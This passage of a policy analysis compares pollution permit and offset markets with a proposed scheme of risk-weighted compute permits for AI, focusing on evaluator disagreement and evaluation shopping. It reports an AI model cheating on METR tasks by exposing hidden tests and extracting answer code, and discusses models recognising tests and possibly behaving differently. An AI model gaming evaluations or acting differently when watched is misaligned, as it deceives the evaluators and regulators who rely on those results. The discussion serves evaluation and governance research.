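If Low and High cut pollution equally, cutting the last unit costs Low about $100 and High about $300, so both gain if Low cuts one more unit and sells High the right to emit it. They keep trading until cutting the last unit costs each of them $150. High buys 25 permits from Low at that price, for a total of $3,750. High ends up $1,875 better off and Low $625 better off, and total pollution is unchanged.

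The government needs to know how much each plant emits, but not what it costs either plant to cut pollution. The 1990 law required power stations to install continuous monitors. A company whose emissions exceeded its permits owed an automatic fine of $2,000 a ton, which rose with inflation, and had to make up the shortfall the following year. The requirement to make up the shortfall matters because, as Cantillon and Slechten (2023) point out in *Market Design for the Environment*, a fine that companies can pay instead of handing over permits acts as a ceiling on the permit price. If permits cost $500 and such a fine were $300, companies would pay the fine and total emissions would exceed the cap.

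Sulphur dioxide emissions fell to about half their 1980 level. Weisbach reports that companies made the cuts faster and more cheaply than expected, and more cheaply than they would have under conventional rules. But Schmalensee and Stavins, in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, attribute a substantial part of the low cost to earlier railroad deregulation, which made it cheaper to ship low-sulphur coal from the western states. The effects of trading and deregulation overlap, because a rule that made every plant install the same cleaning equipment would have given companies less reason to switch to that coal.

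### What happens when there are too many permits?

The EU's carbon market, launched in 2005, covered around 11,000 power stations and factories that produced about 45% of the EU's greenhouse gas emissions. The price of a permit to emit one tonne rose from about €10 in March 2005 to nearly €30 in April 2006. Several countries then published verified emissions that were far below the number of permits they had issued, and the price dropped to about €10 within three days. It later fell to almost zero because companies couldn't save their surplus permits for the market's next phase.

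This collapse happened because accurate figures revealed a surplus that governments had created, not because measurement was poor. Each country set its own cap, and Cantillon and Slechten note that each was tempted to be lenient with its own companies.

The EU later took over setting the cap, but a second surplus of permits built up. Industrial output slumped after the 2008 financial crisis, and other climate policies reduced emissions further. Companies could now save unused permits, which kept the price above zero, but it was low until 2018. A low permit price gives companies little reward for investing in cleaner equipment, however accurately the regulator measures the improvement.

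From 2019, the EU moved permits into a reserve whenever too many were in circulation. In 2018 it had also decided to limit the size of the reserve from 2023 and cancel any permits above the limit. The permit price passed €100 in February 2023 and was about €72 that December. Cantillon and Slechten cite research suggesting that the reserve contributed to the rise, but the reserve can also withdraw too many permits. Companies that expect a tighter cap save permits, which makes the reserve withdraw more and tightens the market further.

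Even with a standard unit, the permit price has been unstable. In 2018–19 its standard deviation was 30% to 40% of its average, compared with 23% for oil. This uncertainty discourages long-term investment. EU countries also disagreed about whether a permit was a commodity or a financial asset. Fraudsters bought permits tax-free in one country, sold them with value-added tax in another and kept the tax. By one estimate, this cost governments about €5 billion.

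### When does trading work?

Weisbach lists five conditions that make carbon dioxide well suited to trading. The gas mixes evenly in the atmosphere, governments can measure it, the cost of cutting it varies between companies, there are many traders, and few people object morally to trading it. Cantillon and Slechten give a similar list for pollution markets in general and, like Weisbach, treat measurement as essential.

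US water quality markets illustrate what happens without good measurement. A regulator can measure what comes out of a factory's pipe, but not the fertiliser that washes off a field. Farms therefore earn credits for practices such as planting cover crops, based on official estimates of how much those practices reduce pollution. In theory the savings should be large, because farms can cut pollution much more cheaply than factories. Yet a 2013 survey found only about three dozen programmes worldwide, and many had few trades. Another obstacle is that US law doesn't require farms to cut this pollution. Some programmes do appear to work, including one in Chesapeake Bay.

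Each unit must also do about the same harm wherever a company emits it. Trading between High and Low saved $2,500 by moving 25 units of pollution from Low to High. If each unit did $120 more damage at High's location, the move would add $3,000 of harm and leave society worse off, a problem Weisbach calls a hot spot. If a toxic chemical were safe only below 50 units in any one area, trading would leave High's neighbours exposed to 75. Carbon dioxide doesn't create this problem because a tonne has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from.

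Sulphur dioxide is a harder case because prevailing winds carry it across state lines. Schmalensee and Stavins report that court decisions, and the regulations that followed, eventually caused the market to collapse. In 2008 a federal court ruled against a planned successor programme, partly because regional trading didn't ensure that each state would cut the pollution it sent to its neighbours. A government can deal with hot spots by setting a separate cap for each area, but that leaves fewer traders in each market.

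A market with few traders can still be useful, even though a company may struggle to find a buyer or learn a fair price. US fuel economy rules, for example, let carmakers sell credits when their vehicles beat the standard. Only manufacturers can trade the credits and they don't publish prices, but one analysis estimated that trading could cut the cost of a 40% improvement in fuel economy by 7% to 16%.

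Finally, companies must believe that the government will enforce the limit, because a monitor can prove a violation but can't make the government act. Cantillon and Slechten warn that when companies can borrow permits from future years, those that have borrowed heavily might refuse to return them, to convince the government that its policy is too expensive and win a more lenient limit.

### How many carbon offsets are real?

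A carbon offset credit represents one tonne of carbon dioxide that a project has removed from the atmosphere or prevented. Companies buy credits to set against their own emissions. Private organisations such as Verra and Gold Standard write the rules, the project's developer calculates the reduction, and an outside certifier checks the calculation, which takes this form:

reduction = *B* − (*P* + *L*)

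*P* is the project's actual emissions. *L* is leakage, the emissions that the project shifts elsewhere, such as when loggers move to the next forest. *B* is the baseline, or what emissions would have been without the project. Nobody can observe the baseline, and a modest error in it can make most of the credits worthless. Suppose a forest project has emissions of 60,000 tonnes and leakage of 10,000 tonnes, and its developer claims a baseline of 100,000 tonnes. The project earns 30,000 credits. If the true baseline was 77,500 tonnes, 22.5% lower than claimed, the project prevented only 7,500 tonnes of emissions, a quarter of what it was credited for.

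In *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024) reviewed the evidence on how many carbon credits matched real emission reductions. They searched almost 65,000 records and kept 65 studies that used randomised trials or other rigorous comparisons. Fourteen of these studies covered 2,346 projects that had sold credits, and the calculation used only those 14. The other 51 evaluated similar projects without credits.

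Probst and colleagues reviewed 972 million credits, about a fifth of all those issued. They estimated that 812 million of them probably didn't represent real reductions, which leaves about 16% that did.

| Type of project | Credits that matched real reductions |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, an industrial greenhouse gas | 68% |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying SF₆, another industrial greenhouse gas | 16% |
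| Efficient cooking stoves | 11% |
| Wind power in China | No statistically significant reduction |
| Forest management in the US | No statistically significant reduction |

The overall figure counts the last two types as zero, which may be too harsh, because a study can miss a small effect. On the other hand, the estimate doesn't account for credits that two projects both claimed or for forests that later burned down. Probst and colleagues also consider 812 million a lower bound, because other studies point to quality problems in project types their review didn't cover. The figures for industrial gases come from only a handful of plants.

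The forest and wind projects failed in different ways. Owners of US forests could earn credits if their land held more carbon than the regional average. Many who joined had already been cutting fewer trees for decades, so they earned credits without changing anything. Wind farms cost a lot to build and earn most of their money from electricity, so revenue from credits rarely determined whether a developer went ahead. In India, developers built wind farms without credits even in less windy places farther from the grid.

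Some plants that destroyed industrial gases appear to have produced more waste gas to be paid for destroying it. Two HFC-23 plants reduced their waste gas during periods when they couldn't claim credits. At SF₆ plants in Russia, waste gas rose to as much as 85 times the standard international estimate. A project developer could accurately measure the gas it destroyed and still earn credits for a reduction that wasn't real.

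Buyers have little reason to prevent this. Weisbach points out that neither the buyer nor the seller of a wildlife habitat credit has an incentive to ensure its quality, whereas someone buying a bicycle does. The buyer of a carbon credit can claim one tonne whether or not anyone would have cut down the forest. But bad publicity does affect demand. Scientists published evidence of worthless credits, and in January 2023 journalists reported that more than 90% of the rainforest credits Verra had certified were worthless. Cantillon and Slechten link these criticisms, along with more frequent forest fires, to a fall in the price of nature-based credits from about $16 at the end of 2022 to $1 in November 2023.

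Quality problems also make credits hard to trade. When exchanges tried to group similar credits, some market participants resisted because they feared ending up with the worst ones.

### What happened when plants stopped choosing their auditors?

The pollution audits in Gujarat had a different weakness, because auditors could measure the pollution but had a strong incentive to misreport it. Since 1996 the state has required certain highly polluting plants to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator.

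Under the system's safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But plants reported paying an average of only 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

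Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were eligible for these audits, most of them textile factories. They randomly placed 233 plants in a treatment group for two years and left the other 240 under the existing system. The treatment had four parts:

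| Part | What changed |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant, which had to use that auditor |
| Central payment | A common fund paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees in the first year, enough to cover a typical audit and a small profit |
| Re-checks | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings without warning the plant |
| Incentive pay, second year only | The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000 |

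To measure accuracy, the researchers compared each auditor's reading with the re-check:

error = (auditor's reading − re-check) / standard deviation of re-checks

For example, one test of water pollution had a legal limit of 30 milligrams per litre. At plants whose waste water received no further treatment, the re-checks averaged 191, with a standard deviation of 203. An auditor who reported 29 at an average plant would have an error of about −0.8 standard deviations. The researchers combined the errors for different pollutants into one score, which determined the auditor's pay.

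The re-checks showed that auditors often filed false reports under the existing system. For particles in smoke, auditors reported that 93% of plants in the control group were within the limit, but re-checks found 59% above it. Auditors reported most plants as just below the limit, presumably to avoid attention. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The treatment cut these false reports by 81%, to roughly 5% of readings.

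Some audit firms worked for plants in both groups, and these firms were less likely to report compliance under the new arrangement. The improvement therefore came at least partly from the same firms reporting more honestly, not just from honest auditors replacing dishonest ones. Some false reporting continued, since auditors under the new arrangement still reported too many particle readings just below the limit.

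Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, readings at treatment plants were 0.21 standard deviations lower than at control plants. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution wasn't statistically significant. The size of the fall is less certain than the improvement in reporting, because a few control plants had extremely high readings. Limiting the influence of those readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

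The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, probably because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, officials had cut off water or electricity at about 10% of the plants that later submitted audits. If the regulator had rarely acted on bad reports, audits might have become more honest without much change in pollution.

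The trial can't show how much each part of the treatment contributed, because every treated plant received the whole package. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they expected the parts to depend on one another. An auditor could keep the higher fee and still take a bribe if there were no re-checks. Even with occasional re-checks, a reputation for leniency would still help an auditor win work if auditors weren't randomly assigned. Random assignment wouldn't be enough if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking samples.

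The evidence on incentive pay, which began only in the second year, is weaker. Reported pollution in the treatment group then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group. This suggests that paying for accuracy helped, but the researchers didn't randomise the timing, and their estimate assumes that nothing else changed between the groups at the start of that year. The trial also can't show whether incentive pay would work if plants still chose their own auditors.

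### Metered and judged quantities

Re-checks worked in Gujarat because a second team could visit the same plant, usually within a couple of weeks, and test for the same pollutants using the same methods. Pollution varies from day to day, but not enough to explain why so many audits reported readings just below the limit.

A regulator can't re-check an offset's baseline in the same way, because no one can observe what the forest would have been without the project. Two research groups independently studied the same 26 forest projects, using different methods and comparison areas. One estimated that 10.5% of the credits were real, and the other 18.5%. Their results for individual projects were only moderately correlated (0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement). Both groups found that most credits weren't real, which is useful for judging the programme as a whole, but they often disagreed about which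 projects were better. Paying verifiers for accuracy would be difficult here, because the regulator would have to score one estimate against another.

Better measurement can reduce the judgement involved. In a randomised trial of efficient stoves in India, 40% of the households that received one also kept using their old stove. Many stove projects estimate use from occasional surveys, in which people may give the answer they think the developer wants. A Gold Standard method that measures stove or fuel use directly had the lowest risk of excess credits among the methods studied. But direct measurement can't show whether a household would have bought a better stove anyway.

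The sulphur dioxide market limited total emissions and required companies to hold a permit for every ton they emitted, so the regulator never had to estimate what a power station would have emitted without the programme. Offset programmes reward the difference between actual emissions and what emissions would otherwise have been, so someone has to estimate that baseline.

Even with accurate monitoring, a carbon market can let emissions exceed the intended cap if it accepts offset credits for reductions that didn't happen. The EU at first let companies use some offset credits in place of carbon permits, then phased them out because of concerns about their reliability. If a company used 100 credits to cover 100 tonnes of its own emissions and only 16 of those credits represented real reductions, total emissions would be 84 tonnes higher than the cap was meant to allow.

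## Can evaluation results be priced when they are not standardised?

Risk-weighted permits combine two numbers that come from very different kinds of measurement:

permits owed = compute used × risk multiplier

A regulator can meter compute, much as it meters sulphur dioxide. Christoph's risk multiplier is more like an offset's baseline, because it depends on an evaluator's judgement of how dangerous a model is. He recommends regulating compute partly because judgements about a model's capabilities are subjective, but his multiplier makes the price depend on those same judgements.

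The permit bill can't be much more accurate than the multiplier. If the compute figure is typically wrong by 1% and the multiplier by 10%, and the two errors are unrelated, the number of permits is typically wrong by

√(1² + 10²) ≈ 10.05%

Measuring compute perfectly would only reduce this to 10%, while halving the error in the multiplier would reduce it to about 5.1%.

### How much does the choice of method change a result?

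In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, its early submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests its answer had to pass. In another, it extracted source code that gave away the answer. The measured time horizon depended on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

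| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. Suppose a regulator set the permit multiplier at 1.0 for a time horizon of eight hours and added 0.1 for each doubling. If permits cost $50 million at a multiplier of 1.0, the developer would owe $52.5 million, $65.7 million or $75.4 million for the same model, depending on which measurement the regulator used. Even under the standard method, the confidence interval runs from about $47 million to $62 million. A model that cheated more would also appear less capable under that method, so its developer would need fewer permits.

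The software around a model can matter as much as the scoring. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games run by the non-profit ARC Prize. A harness is the software that connects the model to the games and determines what it can remember between moves. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness, in which the model keeps its own notes. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used features designed by OpenAI to preserve its private reasoning and condense long conversations. With its reasoning effort set to none, Astra still scored 96.7% in the second harness.

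ARC Prize reports both scores because one compares models under the same conditions, using the standard harness, and the other shows how well a model performs with its developer's tools. A risk multiplier would have to treat developers alike and also reflect what a model can do when someone uses it with every available tool.

People easily mix up such scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's score of 99.9% circulated alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage.

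Developers also dispute evaluators' choices. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations. OpenAI argues that these settings best match how people use its products. It had a commercial reason to want a higher score, but if a higher score meant a larger permit bill, it would have a reason to defend the standard harness instead. Both positions can be defended on technical grounds, so a regulator couldn't settle the dispute just by checking for errors.

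In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean safety institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B on the same public benchmarks. The exercise is useful because the institutes had nothing to gain from a high or low score, although the benchmarks were already too easy to distinguish between the best models. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports two kinds of disagreement.

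Singapore's institute first recorded a score of 89.9% on school mathematics problems, more than 5 percentage points below another institute's result. The three institutes compared code and logs and found that they had extracted answers differently and set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. After they aligned these choices, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, close to the other institutes' scores.

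On a reading-comprehension test, the model scored 73.3 in the UK institute's evaluation, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in the US institute's. The US institute had spent longer improving its instructions to the model and had asked it to reason step by step. None of the institutes had necessarily made a mistake. The UK and US scores were 9.4 points apart, but the institutes reported margins of error of only 0.4 and 0.3 points because those margins didn't include the effect of choosing a different method.

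Results can be hard to compare even when someone repeats the same test. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which proposes a common format for evaluation records, compares published scores with local attempts to reproduce them for three models on 14 benchmarks. The scores on one benchmark could not be compared because the order of the data had changed, so the same procedure selected different questions.

All these examples concern capabilities, which are easier to score than safety. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) argues that the more important a claim is, the harder it tends to be to reproduce. It rates the reproducibility of a developer's conclusion that a model is safe enough as "near zero". This is a position paper arguing for stricter rules, but its point matters for permits because a multiplier would rest on that kind of conclusion.

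### What if the model recognises the test?

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, unlike sulphur dioxide, which is the same gas whether or not a monitor is present. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three main developers did better than its predecessors.

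Measurements of whether models recognise tests also vary with the method used. Li and colleagues found that 11% of the variation in models' ratings of real-use transcripts came from which model had produced the transcript. Questions that worked well for one model could also give results little better than guessing for another.

A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. But it also describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment (whether its aims match what its developer intends) because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

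A permit scheme would need a rule for models that can spot tests, since an evaluator may decline to give a result for them. If the regulator charged a high multiplier whenever an evaluator declined, developers would press evaluators to give a result. But under the normal multiplier, a developer with a dangerous model would benefit from its ability to spot tests.

Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised laboratory tests and fully controlled emissions only during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, similarly told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it hasn't detected an audit. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that sampling can't anticipate new problems. Unlike a car, which produces exhaust on every trip, a model might help someone build a weapon only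 once in millions of conversations, so sampling could miss it.

*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes an audit that would limit what an evaluator claims when a model may have recognised the test. An evaluator might report that it saw no dangerous behaviour under particular conditions, without claiming that the model would behave the same way under others. Such a report is more honest than a precise safety score, but it gives a regulator little basis for choosing between multipliers of 0.9 and 1.1.

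### How much is a lucky result worth?

Disagreement between evaluators becomes more harmful when developers can choose which result to submit. Suppose permits for a training run cost $50 million at a multiplier of 1.0, and the multipliers that accredited evaluators would give the model are normally distributed, with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The evaluators use different methods but would all find the same faults. Each evaluation costs the developer $1 million, and evaluations can run at the same time, so buying more causes no extra delay.

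| Evaluations bought | Average of the lowest multiplier | Permit saving | Extra fees | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 0.944 | $2.8m | $1m | $1.8m |
| 3 | 0.915 | $4.2m | $2m | $2.2m |
| 4 | 0.897 | $5.1m | $3m | $2.1m |
| 5 | 0.884 | $5.8m | $4m | $1.8m |

A developer that may submit its best result gains most by buying three evaluations. If every developer does this, demand for evaluations triples, but no model is any safer. The average multiplier falls to 0.915, so the same permits cover about 9% more compute (1/0.915 ≈ 1.09).

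The regulator could issue 8.5% fewer permits to bring compute back down, but that would be unfair to developers that bought only one evaluation, which would often be small developers. A second evaluation saves an average of 5.6% of the permit bill, so if it costs $1 million, it is worth buying only when the permits cost more than about $18 million.

The saving is proportional to how much the evaluators disagree. If the standard deviation were 0.2, three evaluations would save $8.5 million instead of $4.2 million. Developers would therefore have a financial reason to resist common standards for evaluators.

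Random disagreement between evaluators doesn't remove the reward for making a model safer. A developer that improves its model enough to lower every evaluator's multiplier by 0.1 still saves $5 million, whether it buys one evaluation or three. The harm comes from letting the developer choose which result to use, because that loosens the cap without improving safety.

A consistently lenient evaluator is a more serious problem. If developers know that one accredited evaluator's multipliers are usually 0.1 lower than everyone else's, each developer can save $5 million by hiring that evaluator once, with no unfavourable results to hide. The lenient evaluator then takes business from stricter ones.

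The example is also somewhat pessimistic, because real evaluators may find different faults. In the base case, a second evaluator with an independent 50% chance of finding any remaining fault would be worth $2 million to the developer in avoided losses. Buying several evaluations could therefore make a model safer if the developer acted on the results it didn't submit.

### How did regulators deal with disagreement between banks?

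Banking is the closest precedent for a risk multiplier. International rules require banks to fund part of their lending with their own capital, in proportion to its risk:

minimum capital = loans × risk weight × 8%

Large banks can use their own models to estimate risk, with their supervisors' approval, and a lower estimate leaves them with more money to lend. A bank with $1 billion of loans and a risk weight of 50% needs at least $40 million of capital. If its model lowers the weight to 40%, it needs only $32 million.

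In 2013 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international banking rules, published a comparison of 32 large banks that had assessed the same hypothetical portfolio. The banks mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but they disagreed on how risky each one was and gave the portfolio different risk weights. For a bank with a capital ratio of 10%, differences in method alone could move the ratio by as much as 2 percentage points in either direction, though most banks were within 1 point.

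Agreement on how borrowers rank is encouraging, but a bank's capital requirement depends on the level of risk. An AI regulator that trusted evaluators' rankings more than their scores could give the safest model the lowest multiplier. But because there are so few frontier developers, one company's bill would depend heavily on its rivals' results, and a model could get a discount merely because the others were worse.

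In 2017, the Basel Committee changed its rules so that a bank's total risk-weighted assets (its assets multiplied by their risk weights) must eventually be at least 72.5% of the figure from a standard formula. If the formula gives $80 billion, the bank has to use at least $58 billion, even if its own models give $45 billion. Its minimum capital, at 8% of risk-weighted assets, rises from $3.6 billion to $4.6 billion. The Committee also restricted banks' use of models for lending to large companies and other financial institutions, which default too rarely to provide much data for testing a model.

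Regulators made risk weights workable partly by relying less on banks' models, even though banks have far more data on losses than AI evaluators do. An AI permit scheme would have one advantage, because it would use outside evaluators, whereas banks were assessing their own loans. But much of that advantage disappears if developers choose the evaluators.

### Which remedies would help?

A regulator could require developers to register every evaluation before it begins, and could then use the average of the results. Buying more evaluations would no longer lower the expected multiplier. Three evaluations would still help a developer that wanted a more predictable bill, because averaging them would reduce the standard deviation from 0.1 to about 0.06. If the regulator used the worst result instead, a second evaluation would raise the permit bill by an average of $2.8 million, so few developers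 would want one.

After their 2024 exercise, the safety institutes suggested registering experiments in advance to agree on methods before seeing the results. The register would need to record precisely the model version, settings, questions and scoring. Evaluators that keep their questions secret, as AVERI did in its pilot with Google, could deposit a sealed copy for the regulator to check later.

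Registration wouldn't stop a developer from hiring an evaluator it already knew to be lenient. A developer could also imitate several evaluators' published methods in-house and register only the evaluation most likely to go well.

Having the regulator assign evaluators would deal with both problems, but the developer would still be exposed to luck. A multiplier one standard deviation too high would cost it $5 million. The regulator could reduce this to $2.9 million by assigning three evaluators and averaging their results, which would cost an extra $2 million.

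Developers would probably demand a right of appeal, which could bring shopping back. Suppose a developer could request a second evaluation whenever its first multiplier was above 1.0, and keep the lower result. It would appeal half the time, at an average cost of $0.5 million, and save an average of $2.4 million on permits. The regulator could make appeals less attractive by averaging the two results, or limit them to errors such as the ones the institutes found in their mathematics scores.

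Re-checking AI evaluations is less effective than re-checking pollution audits was in Gujarat. A second evaluator can catch a careless or dishonest one by examining the logs, but the reading-comprehension scores show that careful evaluators can also disagree. Paying evaluators more when their results match would encourage them to use the same method, whether or not it was good.

How well coarse bands deal with imprecise results depends on their width. Suppose the regulator rounds every multiplier to 0.8, 1.0 or 1.2, with boundaries at 0.9 and 1.1. A developer whose true multiplier is 1.0 has a 16% chance of reaching the lowest band with one evaluation and a 40% chance with three. Buying three saves it an average of $4 million, almost as much as without bands.

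If the bands were 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4, with boundaries at 0.8 and 1.2, buying three evaluations would save the same developer only $1.3 million, which is less than the extra fees. But for a developer whose true multiplier was 1.2, right on a boundary, buying three would raise the chance of getting the lower multiplier from 50% to 87.5% and save $7.5 million on average. Wide bands therefore discourage most developers from shopping but encourage it in borderline cases, where the regulator most needs an accurate result.

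Brundage and colleagues propose assurance levels, which are bands that grade the audit rather than the model. A regulator could give a smaller discount for a good result at a low assurance level, which would reward developers for giving evaluators more access.

A floor on the multiplier limits the damage from very lenient results. In the original example, a floor of 0.9 would reduce the average saving for a developer that buys three evaluations from $4.2 million to $3.5 million, so shopping would still pay. A developer whose true multiplier was 0.8 would also lose about $5 million of its discount. A floor of 0.725, like the one for banks, would rarely make a difference because few results would fall below it.

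Pass-or-fail conditions can work even when no precise number is available. METR did not consider any of the three time horizons a robust measurement, but it still concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, because other evidence suggested that Sol wasn't far ahead of existing models. A threshold close to a model's capabilities is much harder to apply, as METR's wide estimate of the speed-up in Anthropic's research showed.

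METR's verdict on Sol also relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR said the review didn't change its conclusions but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. If a regulator made a valuable permission depend on such a verdict, it would need to guarantee the evaluator's access to evidence and right to publish. It would also need to assign the evaluator, because developers have more reason to look for a lenient one when the decision is all-or-nothing.

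Assigning evaluators and registering every evaluation would do the most to stop developers from choosing their results, but neither would make the results measure risk more accurately.

### What do the current standards cover?

Existing standards cover how to run an evaluation more than how to interpret the result. The AI Evaluator Forum published the first version of its standard, AEF-1, in December 2025. Two evaluators could meet all of its minimum conditions and still use different harnesses, such as ARC Prize's two. Adan and colleagues point out that the drafters of standards such as AEF-1 mostly came from organisations that already had the infrastructure to comply. Requiring AEF-1 for accreditation could keep out new evaluators while evaluators are in short supply.

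The international network of government institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, completed its first best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. The guide covers tests in which software grades a model's answers. It recommends grading every model the same way but allows evaluators to adapt their prompts to get the best performance from each one. It leaves open whether a cheaper version of a test that uses less compute counts as good practice.

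The guide excludes most of the evidence that a risk multiplier would need:

- attempts to defeat a model's safeguards
- tests of agents that carry out long tasks
- measurements of how a model tends to behave
- studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous
- the interpretation of results

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026) reports that members of the network met in Seoul and discussed which practices to standardise next. In a separate account of what the institutes agree on, it notes that evaluations do not always measure risk. How flexible a standard report template should be is also unresolved.

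The US standards agency, NIST, has outlined a broad standard for testing AI that would help organisations choose suitable methods. It does not prescribe specific methods because AI and the methods for testing it are changing quickly.

California is building institutions before it has a common test, as neither SB 53 nor the state's new laws on auditors and verification organisations set a scale for comparing models' safety. Ziosi and colleagues discuss how detailed developers' safety frameworks should be and how the state should sort incident reports. These frameworks and reports could eventually provide some of the data that evaluators lack.

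Brundage and colleagues would add an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of US public companies. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. It could also investigate an evaluator whose results were consistently lower than everyone else's, but it would still have to work out whether that evaluator was too lenient or the others were too strict.

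### Would early standards fix bad tests in place?

A standard can remain in force after the test it was designed for is out of date. On ARC-AGI-3's standard harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra 62.7%, all within 2026. A multiplier based on that test would have needed a new scale almost every time OpenAI released a model. Once a score affects what companies pay, those that benefit from the old scale will resist changing it.

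A fixed test also gives developers something to train for. *The Evaluation Differential* describes training by OpenAI that reduced the hidden misbehaviour researchers observed but made models more aware of their situation. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the tests. If permits depended on the official score, developers would have more reason to keep any training that raised it, whatever caused the improvement.

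The international network's guide warns that automated grading encourages evaluators to measure whatever software can score easily. A standard that used automated grading to make results more consistent could make them less relevant to the most serious risks.

Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may entrench ineffective policies but delay leaves society exposed. They present SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later rules without deciding everything now.

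The best reply to the case against early standards is to standardise practices that should remain useful when the tests change. Evaluators could register their plans, name the exact model version, publish their settings, keep logs for another evaluator to inspect and report every result. When the institutes' mathematics scores differed, for example, the logs revealed the cause, even though the test was already out of date. Brundage and colleagues also propose that audit findings lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, and a standard could similarly give each official test an expiry date.

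This reply is convincing for evaluation in general but less so for multipliers, because consistent procedures don't produce a common scale of risk. A levy refund for completing an approved evaluation, whatever the result, could start with procedural standards alone. Setting a multiplier of 0.9 would require evidence that the model poses less risk than one with a multiplier of 1.0.

### Which parts of the pollution comparison hold?

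| Part of the comparison | Does it hold? |
|---|---|
| Measuring the regulated quantity | Yes for compute, if auditors can tell training from other work |
| Trading permits under a fixed cap | Yes if the aim is to limit total compute |
| Equal harm from each unit | No |
| Removing the client's choice of auditor | Yes, as a way to reduce the pressure to please clients |
| Checking an auditor with a second measurement | Partly, because careful evaluators can disagree |
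| Estimating an offset's baseline | Closest match to the risk multiplier |

Permit trading can achieve less because the same amount of compute can do more harm at one developer than at another. Permits go to whoever will pay the most for compute, and that developer may be the least careful. Moving a million chip-hours to it from a developer with strong safeguards could increase total risk even though total compute stayed the same. The multiplier is meant to correct for this problem, which is similar to a pollution hot spot, so the scheme depends most on evaluations when developers differ most in how careful they are.

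A model can also change after an evaluator has tested it. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that users and auditors often can't tell whether a company is still offering the certified version, or whether another provider has substituted a modified one. A permit discount for a model assumes that the evaluation result still applies, whereas a power station's pollution reading only has to be correct for the month it covers. The regulator would need a way to identify the certified version and a rule for when a change requires a new evaluation.

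The comparison with offsets is also limited because an offset's baseline cannot be observed, whereas an evaluator can test the same model again, examine its internal workings and watch how people use it. The estimate that only 16% of offset credits represented real reductions therefore does not indicate what share of AI evaluations would be worthless. It does show how large errors can become when neither buyer nor seller benefits from accuracy.

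An international scheme would add another opportunity for leniency. Christoph suggests that countries could recognise each other's audits to reduce the burden on responsible developers. If one country's evaluators were known to give multipliers 0.1 lower than the rest, a developer could save $5 million on $50 million of permits by having its model evaluated there. That country would attract evaluation business, while people everywhere would bear the extra risk. EU governments had a similar incentive to be lenient when each set its own carbon cap.
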